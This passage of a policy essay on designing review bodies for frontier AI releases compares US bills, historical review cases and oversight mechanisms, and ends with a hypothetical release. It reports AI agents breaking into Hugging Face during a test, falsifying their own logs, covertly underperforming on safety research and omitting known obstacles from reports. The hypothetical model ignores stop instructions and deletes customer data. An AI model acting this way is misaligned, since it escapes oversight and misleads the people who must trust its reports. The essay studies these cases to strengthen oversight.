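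On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version, which would let states keep stronger laws. The bill's text was still unavailable a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill also relies on independent verifiers, but a company would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. A model would therefore stay unreleased by default, the opposite of what De Mooy recommends for the voluntary review.

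The SAFE AI Act would give the government the largest role. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and had a discussion draft by early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

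| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who can stop a release | Likely result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, voluntary stage | Industry-funded standards body | The company itself | Release |
| Hassabis, compulsory stage | Industry-funded standards body | The same body, through its tests | No release |
| Anthropic, June plan | The developer, then an evaluator it engages | The government | Release |
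| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The government (in the June draft, a court) | Release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The government, by withholding approval | No release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | Release, if the model meets the standards |

In the announcement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process" but don't explain how a company could appeal. The Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is the timing of its other measures, most of which would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, for example, those measures would begin in September 2028.

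A separate bill, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off an AI system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that this power would apply only if the incident happened outside structured testing and the company offered the system to others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered that breach, which came to light two days before Lieu introduced it.

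### Expertise, speed and capture

Supporters of private verifiers argue that the government doesn't yet know what to test. The *Washington Examiner* piece gives this as the reason not to simply fund government testers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement from Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He would rather have verifiers compete than have Congress write perfect rules and freeze them.

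The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) traces the idea to the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023. Under their proposal, the government sets the goals, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. FAI expects developers to avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive.

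Developers may also avoid verifiers known to be strict. FAI says the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier that did biased or shoddy work. But shoddy work would be hard to spot, because disasters are rare and a clean record is therefore weak evidence of good work. Suppose a lenient verifier approves models that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a strict one approves models with a 0.1% chance. After 50 approvals, the strict verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record, but the lenient one still has a 60% chance. To tell them apart, the department would have to recheck their work, which would take much of the expertise it relies on verifiers to provide.

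Other critics want the government to write the standards itself. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined dozens of organisations and individuals in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Schiff has argued that voluntary restraint can't last, because companies that put safety first risk falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

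A public agency can end up depending on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Government evaluators inside an AI company would see more than outsiders do, but they would still depend on its engineers to explain what they saw. Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports compulsory audits, warns in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

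California's 2025 law is a compromise in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before committing to stricter rules, but says the state needs stronger evaluators and better information about serious incidents.

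Politicians can capture a review body too. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned after the Fable shutdown that the government could now use export controls against any AI company that became inconvenient. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's standards body would not take that power away. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary another way to stop a release, though under written standards. Industry funding would make it harder for an administration to cut a standards body's funding, but it would also give the companies more influence over the body.

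### Prospects in the next Congress

None of the three bills is law, and any that hasn't passed by early January will lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might get a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The Democrats, who sponsor most of these proposals, will control both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 to 44, four short of the 60 votes a bill usually needs to overcome a filibuster. They would also need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Trump prefers voluntary commitments, and AP reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

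It is also unclear which committee would prepare an AI bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take the subject away from their committees.

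## What the cases show about designing a review body for AI

The committee leaders who want to keep AI bills for themselves know that whoever prepares a decision gains power over it. A few rules determine how much power they gain, and the cases differ on nearly all of those rules.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who appoints the reviewers | Who decides what they review | Can the authority amend? | If nobody decides | Other evidence | Cost of an override | What becomes public |
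|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Five Hundred, Athens | A lottery, for one year | The Council, though the Assembly could order an item | Yes | No decree | Any citizen could speak | A majority vote | Some decrees, on stone |
| Oregon school budgets | Voters elect the school board | State law | No | The legal levy, sometimes too little to open schools | Little; voters overlooked state aid | Possibly closed schools | The budget and the vote |
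| Challenger launch review | NASA and its contractors | Each level, for the level above | Yes | No launch on paper, launch in practice | Almost none at the top | High: NASA would not defy the contractor | Nothing before the accident |
| FDA drug committees | The FDA | The FDA | Yes | The drug stays off the market | FDA staff reviews | Criticism and resignations | Briefings and each member's vote |
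| US vaccine committee | The Health Secretary | The CDC and the committee | Yes, after the committee votes | Old advice stands; new vaccines get no guaranteed coverage | Medical societies | A lawsuit, if the CDC bypasses it | Meetings and votes |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The framework, and the group in unclear cases | Yes | No launch | Board committee, outside assessors | None fixed | One sentence in a system card |
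| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Not stated | Mostly the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Launches can go ahead between reports | Internal critics, sometimes METR | The board sees the criticism | A redacted report |
| US government review of 2026 | The agencies | The NSA director, for models that companies submit | Yes | Release | The company's own tests | Unclear, possibly export controls | Almost nothing |

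Eight cases can't show which column matters most, because they differ in so many ways. Oregon and the vaccine committee come closest to showing it, since in each case one rule or one set of people changed while most other things stayed the same. Oregon raised its default, and officials could no longer push through such large budgets. Kennedy replaced the vaccine committee's members, and the new committee soon reversed advice that had long seemed settled. The evidence is therefore strongest for the default and the appointments. The case for the other choices below rests more on theory and on single failures such as Challenger.

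People were listing these choices for AI before companies had much experience of them. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) ask what such a board should be responsible for, what legal form it should take, who should sit on it, how it should decide and what resources it needs. They think no single design suits every company. They also warn that apparent formalities matter. For example, if the quorum is too high, the board may be unable to act. Their questions are mostly about the board itself, but the table suggests that the rules around it deserve as much attention, especially the default and the right to amend.

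Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI company to say publicly who inside it can say no, who outside it checks its work, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. For them, an answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a measurable number and a stop that someone has used or tested, though a company may also admit that it has never tested one. Three of the four authors disclose an interest in the subject because they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

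### Fixed triggers and a way round a closed gate

A review body can't check a model that nobody shows it. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without asking the board it shared with OpenAI, and the FDA can avoid unwelcome advice by not calling a meeting of its advisers. Schuett and colleagues describe a similar failure at Axon, which makes Tasers. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned.

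The obvious remedy is a list of events that automatically start a review. For an AI model, these could include the start of a training run above a certain size, the first use by staff, a score above a fixed mark on a public benchmark and any widening of access. The list should probably cover incidents too. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If any unauthorised internet access had started a review, they might have understood it two months earlier.

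A company can write fixed triggers so that they never apply, and a model can fall just below a threshold. A very long list of triggers is no better, since an overloaded authority tends to approve whatever she receives.

So the triggers need a supplement, and the US House of Representatives has one. Its committees can kill a bill by never sending it to the full House, but a discharge petition lets members go round them. The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2019) explains the steps:

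1. The committee has had the bill for at least 30 legislative days (roughly, days on which the House meets).
2. A member files a petition. Others can add or withdraw their signatures, and the House publishes their names.
3. At 218 signatures, a majority of the 435 members, the list freezes. The motion then waits at least seven more legislative days.
4. A signer announces that he or she will call up the motion, and the Speaker schedules it within two legislative days.
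5. After 20 minutes of debate, the House votes on whether to take the bill away from the committee.

House leaders can still preempt the petition. If the committee sends the bill to the House, the petition lapses. The Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, can also propose its own terms and drop the petition, though supporters can try to vote that down.

Discharge petitions rarely succeed directly. Members filed 563 of them from 1931 to 2003. Only 47 got enough signatures, and two of the bills became law this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Discharge Rule in the House*. But the House used other routes to take up ten bills whose petitions had enough signatures, and eight of those became law. A count of successful petitions therefore understates the effect that the threat of a petition can have.

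No discharge petition succeeded between 2015 and the start of 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Forced House Votes Take Off as Rank-and-File Flex Their Power* (2025). ABC Audio's *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026) counts eight successes so far in the current Congress. The latest was for a bill to make the government release more of its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. All 214 Democrats signed, but only four Republicans did. Yet the House passed the bill by 419 votes to 4 on 1 December, using a faster procedure, according to WSB Radio's *House overwhelmingly passes 2nd Epstein files transparency bill*. About 200 Republicans voted publicly for the bill after declining to sign the petition that brought it to a vote.

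An AI company would have to adapt the House discharge petition. Members of Congress know which bills are stuck, but a chief executive may not know that a model exists, so the request for review has to come from staff. Five engineers might be enough to start a review within one working day. Their names should stay confidential, because a company can dismiss an engineer more easily than House leaders can remove a member. The petition's waiting periods would also have to be shorter. Brookings' *Don't count on the House discharge rule to raise the debt limit* lists them as one reason the petition is ill-suited to quick action.

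With such a low bar, five determined people could ask for a review of every launch. A reasonable limit is to let their request start a short review but not stop the launch by itself.

### Several plans and the right to change them

Unlike Oregon's voters, a chief executive who receives a single recommendation can change it, but she may not know what else is feasible. Companies can release similar models on very different terms. In April 2026 OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, while Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* judged the two models about equally capable of a cyberattack, with GPT-5.5 perhaps slightly behind. Either company could presumably have considered the other's plan.

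A release file could therefore contain at least four plans: a general launch, a launch with some functions switched off, access for vetted users only, and a delay to fix a named fault. The drafters would describe the risks, costs and evidence for each in the same terms. They could still pad the list with plans that nobody would choose, to make their favourite look moderate, so any reviewer should be able to add a plan, as any citizen could in the Athenian Assembly.

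If the chief executive changes a plan at the last minute, for example by swapping one monitor for another, she may approve a combination that nobody has tested. The riders added to proposals in the Athenian assembly mostly did not carry this risk. The company could send any change that loosens a safeguard back to the testers for a day or two, and let changes that tighten one take effect immediately.

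Gilligan and Krehbiel's model implies that reviewers may also put less effort into their work if they expect the authority to rewrite it. This is probably a smaller problem for full-time testing staff than for members of Congress with many other duties. If it does arise, the company can keep the right to amend but require a written reason for each change.

A board that decides by vote also has to settle the order in which it votes on the plans. Its members could rank the plans in writing before they discuss them. If the rankings form a cycle, as Anna, Ben and Carla's did, everyone can see that the voting order will decide the result, and the chair can't quietly choose which plan is voted on last.

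### Defaults and deadlines

The right default depends on what the drafter wants, which the chief executive may not know. A default close to her own preference is safest, because in the school budget model it gave little leverage to either a drafter who wants to launch or a cautious one.

At an AI company, the default if the chief executive rejects a general launch could be a limited release on terms the board approved months earlier, such as vetted customers and the existing monitoring. She would still have a product to sell, so the drafter couldn't pressure her to approve the launch by presenting no release as the only alternative. This default is safe only if a limited release is acceptable for the model in question. For models at the highest danger level, the default should probably be no release, even though that strengthens a drafter who wants to launch, because wrongly releasing such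 a model could be much worse than wrongly withholding it.

If the reviewers miss their deadline, the chief executive should be free to decide without them, provided she records that she did. If she misses hers, the model's release status should not change. OpenAI's rule against a "filibuster" sets no such deadline.

Internal use needs its own default, since staff often already have the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every AI agent inside an organisation should have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. A company could treat staff access to a new model the same way, ending it after three weeks unless someone renews it. But expiry dates interrupt research, and busy managers may start renewing everything without review.

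### A second set of findings

Moore learned about Challenger's boosters only through the people who had certified them. Schuett and colleagues expect AI ethics boards to have the same trouble, because a company might, deliberately or not, withhold information, deliver it late or bury the important part in a long document. They advise boards to combine and cross-check several sources, and they consider internal auditors and outside assessors the most objective. They also suggest building good relationships with a few trusted employees, which takes more time but may give a less biased picture.

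A second tester adds more when its testing is independent of the first's. Suppose the company's own testers miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time and an outside laboratory does too. Both will miss it only 4% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but may miss it nearly 20% of the time if the laboratory reruns the company's tests. In the second case, the laboratory's results will make the chief executive more confident without good reason.

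Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra found different problems. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra taking malicious actions in up to 12% of simulated runs where it was unclear whether internet access was in scope. Apollo Research found the model falsifying data labels in 0.17% of cases in a simulated research task. A chief executive who had hired only one of these testers would have missed the other's finding.

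A second estimate is also useful when a model is close to a threshold. Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, one version of which is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and possibly as much as threefold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic can't be confident of its conclusion given that range. METR's figure refers to a different internal model, and faster research isn't necessarily faster progress, but without it readers would not have known how close Mythos 5.2 might be to the threshold.

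Dissent inside the review body has to reach the authority in the dissenter's own words. The simplest rule lets any reviewer attach one page that nobody else can edit. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the challenge must come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. If staff write up the challenge afterwards, the record shows that someone listened, but not that the challenge could have changed anything. A one-page limit keeps the file readable, but a reviewer could still dissent every time, and readers would then learn to skip the page.

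All this takes money and time, and outsiders need access to secret models. But OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

### Who picks the reviewers, and who can remove them

Kennedy could change the vaccine committee's advice by changing its members, and OpenAI's leaders could do the same to the Safety Advisory Group by letting one-year terms run out. An AI company could instead let directors who are not responsible for the launch, such as a safety committee of the board, choose the members.

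Google closed its external AI council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. Schuett and colleagues pay particular attention to a board's first appointments, and recommend that a separate committee with enough time and expertise make them. They think a board is more independent if its members then choose their own successors. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never because of how a member decided a case.

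Control over a review body's funding can have the same effect as a power of dismissal. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what Facebook and Instagram may remove, had a budget of $20 million a year when Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote about it. Meta paid for several years in advance through a trust, so it couldn't cut off the funds after an unwelcome ruling. For AI, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a fund that all the companies pay into and an independent body runs. They point to NASA as a model, where the team that checks safety-critical software is separate from the developers in its technical work, management and budget.

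A company could also choose reviewers by lottery, if there are enough qualified people. Suppose ten of the 40 available experts nearly always favour a launch. A chief executive who picks five reviewers can choose all of them from those ten. If the company draws five at random, the chance that three or more come from the ten is about 9%. Drawing a new panel for each release also makes it harder to court the members beforehand.

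A randomly chosen panel may know little about the company's systems, so a mixture might work better, with two permanent reviewers who know the company and three drawn by lot. Boards inside the company generally find information more easily, but outside boards are harder to shut down. A body that chooses its own successors and that nobody can dismiss might drift away from the people it should serve. Fixed terms reduce this risk but don't remove it.

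### Reasons, names and forecasts

Overriding a review body should be possible but not too easy. The simplest way to ensure this is to require whoever does it to write down why. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the published record to name anyone who overrode a warning. They also want later reviewers to judge the decision by what that person knew at the time, because otherwise executives will choose whatever is easiest to defend. A release reviewer could similarly keep a clean record by objecting to everything, just as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

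If a decision is published under someone's name, that person also needs the means to reverse it. A company can test whether it is able to cut off access by holding a drill, in which staff pick a date, cut off a group of test accounts and time how long it takes. A drill can reveal problems, such as only one person having the password, before the company has to cut off access for real.

Reasons are easier to judge later if they include forecasts. When the British institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, it predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the network took five months to build and that, according to the institute, models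 solved it the first time it was used. Because the institute had made its prediction in advance, anyone could see how far the experts had underestimated the pace of AI progress.

Review bodies could do this routinely. Before a launch, the reviewers and the launch team would each write down the chance of some event that anyone can check, such as a bypass of the safeguards becoming public within 60 days. A common score is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better:

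| | Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Launch team | 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 |

The chief executive could learn little from one launch, but after 20 or 30 such forecasts would have some idea whose warnings to believe. The method works best for fairly common events, since a catastrophe with a one in a thousand chance will probably never appear in the record. It also can't score a forecast about a launch that the company cancelled. To limit this problem, forecasters should give a figure for every plan in the file, so that one figure applies whichever plan the authority chooses.

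### Speed, secrecy and a new veto

Some decisions can't wait two weeks for review. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, the company has to restrict it within hours, so it should be able to tighten safeguards in an emergency without prior review. It could also release an urgent security fix first and have it reviewed within three days.

The people who order an emergency stop shouldn't be able to keep it in place indefinitely. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade that body within days that Fable 5 should stay off the market.

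The objection is stronger for ordinary launches, because users go without a useful model during the review. Companies could at least show how long reviews take. Rosenbacke and colleagues want them to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and to say in advance which checks must finish before the next step. They admit that companies will try to manipulate these numbers, and that a long review may still be a bad one.

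Secrecy is easier to reconcile with review, because the decision record and the dangerous details can go to different readers. Under the proposal, an outside supervisor reads everything, and the public gets a summary of who decided, whether anyone objected and what happened afterwards. The company can keep the evidence secret, but it must disclose that the record exists and give a reason and a time limit for anything it withholds. The remaining risk is that lobbyists and foreign governments can use a published list of who holds which power to work out whom to pressure.

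Most of the choices above let the authority override the reviewers in writing. They therefore avoid the most serious objection to these rules, which is that they give a veto to people who are accountable to hardly anyone. A company that wants the reviewers' objections to be binding can still let its directors override them in some cases. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the directors could override the ethics board if they reach the same majority, which would make strong objections harder to override than weak ones. If the reviewers object by four votes to one, for example, eight of ten directors would have to vote for the launch.

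A company could still ignore a binding decision. Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence would be liability for breach of contract. A company that expected a launch to earn billions might decide to pay the damages. A real veto would therefore have to come from the law, which would raise the same problems of delay and political control as the current bills.

### When an AI model writes the file

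A release file can run to hundreds of pages, so companies have good reason to let AI draft it. The model that drafts it could be the one under review. How well AI does the drafting probably depends on whether the task has a clear measure of success. When Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce ten known alignment failures in other models, the best of the agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

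Judging what is worth doing seems harder for AI models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Four researchers read each group of proposals, scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs with confident judgements and a clear gap in score. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the other models' results were hard to distinguish from chance.

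General ability did not seem to help much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so the results do not reliably show which model judges best.

The test may also understate what both the researchers and the model can do. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and noted that the model couldn't search the web. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models design experiments, pays each of its human experts to study the field for 4 to 16 hours first. Choosing between research proposals also differs from choosing between release plans, though both require a sense of which risks matter.

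The human researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% afterwards, counting only the judgements they felt strongly about. One reviewer's quick verdict therefore appears unreliable. A review body could copy the researchers' procedure by having its members score the plans alone, discuss them in pairs and then score them again.

Drafting also requires honest reporting, and the evidence on that is less favorable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* says OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on coding tasks when testers framed them as safety research.

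Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had nine AI systems each write papers on 15 open scientific problems. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed a research integrity check, most often because the model described work it had not done, according to Inc. Russia. GPT-6 Astra did the checking and also wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed. Human scientists agreed with its judgements of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the totals are rough.

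Spot checks would usually catch a careless drafter. If a file contains 200 factual claims and ten are false, a reviewer who checks 30 at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one claim is false, the chance is 15%. Checking the claims in a file also can't reveal what the model left out, which is the failing that OpenAI reported.

To catch omissions, the reviewers need a list of every test, and the drafter must not be able to edit that list. The testing software could produce it automatically. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same rule to AI agents in general and want a separate system to record the agents' activity. In July, agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their own logs. If the reviewers had the list of tests, a model could write the long technical chapters while people wrote the summary, the plans and the recommendation.

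### A hypothetical release, day by day

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron. Leila, the chief executive, decides whether to launch models. The board's safety committee has appointed two permanent reviewers and keeps a pool of 40 outside experts. A review starts if a model scores 70 on a hacking benchmark or if five engineers request one. All the days below are working days.

On day 1, Heron scores 68. The product manager calls it a minor update and wants to launch on day 5. Under the benchmark rule alone, nobody would review it.

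On day 2, five engineers ask for a review in confidence because they have seen Heron carry on with a task after a user told it to stop. The safety committee's secretary opens the review, and the reviewers have until day 10. Staff can keep using Heron until day 15, when their access ends unless someone renews it.

On day 3, the secretary draws three more reviewers by lot. Before seeing any results, the five set the rule that customers can let Heron work unattended only if it obeys at least 99% of instructions to stop. An outside laboratory gets the model on the same day as the company's testers.

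On day 6, an AI model drafts the technical chapters but mentions only 13 of the 14 tests listed in the testing software. In the missing test, Heron ignored the instruction to stop in 6 of 200 trials (3%), which is below the pass mark. A tester adds the result.

On day 8, the outside laboratory reports 30 failures in 200 trials. The two teams compare methods and find that the laboratory used longer tasks, which are closer to what customers do.

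*Day 9.* The reviewers score four plans alone, discuss them in pairs and score them again. They and the launch team each forecast the chance that, within 90 days, a customer will suffer serious damage because Heron ignored an instruction to stop:

| Plan | Reviewers | Launch team | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch everything | 40% | 10% | Damage to customers |
| Launch without unattended work | 3% | 1% | The most popular function has to wait |
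| Everything, for 200 vetted customers | 20% | 4% | Most of the revenue has to wait |
| Retrain for four weeks, then launch | 5% | 2% | A rival launches first |

On day 10, four reviewers recommend launching Heron without letting it work unattended. The fifth prefers retraining and attaches a page explaining why. Leila reads the page and calls him. She then accepts the majority's plan but allows 50 vetted customers to let Heron work unattended. That loosens a safeguard, so the plan goes back to the testers.

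On day 12, the testers rehearse cutting off the 50 accounts. The first attempt takes 40 minutes because the only person who can order the cutoff is on a plane. The company names a deputy, and the second attempt takes four minutes. The reviewers forecast a 12% chance of serious damage under the amended plan, while the launch team forecasts 2%. A rival released a similar model the day before.

On day 13, Leila signs the plan and writes half a page on why she departed from the recommendation. She writes that the 50 customers have agreed to keep backups, that she thinks the company will learn more from these customers than from further tests, and that she will end the trial after the first serious incident. The safety committee gets the complete file and has two days to stop the launch. It asks how often the customers make backups and lets the launch go ahead.

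On day 15, Heron launches, ten working days later than the product manager wanted. The public summary names Leila and reports that she overrode her reviewers on one point. The company leaves out the kind of task that makes Heron ignore instructions, but promises to publish it once the fault is fixed.

Two months later, one of the 50 customers reports that Heron deleted a week of orders after an employee had told it to stop. The customer restores most of them from a backup, and Leila ends the trial that afternoon. The safety committee reviews her decision and finds it reasonable given what she knew, though she gave too little weight to the laboratory's longer tests. The reviewers' forecast of 12% scores 0.77 and the launch team's forecast of 2% scores 0.96, both poor results. The secretary puts both forecasts into the file for the next model.
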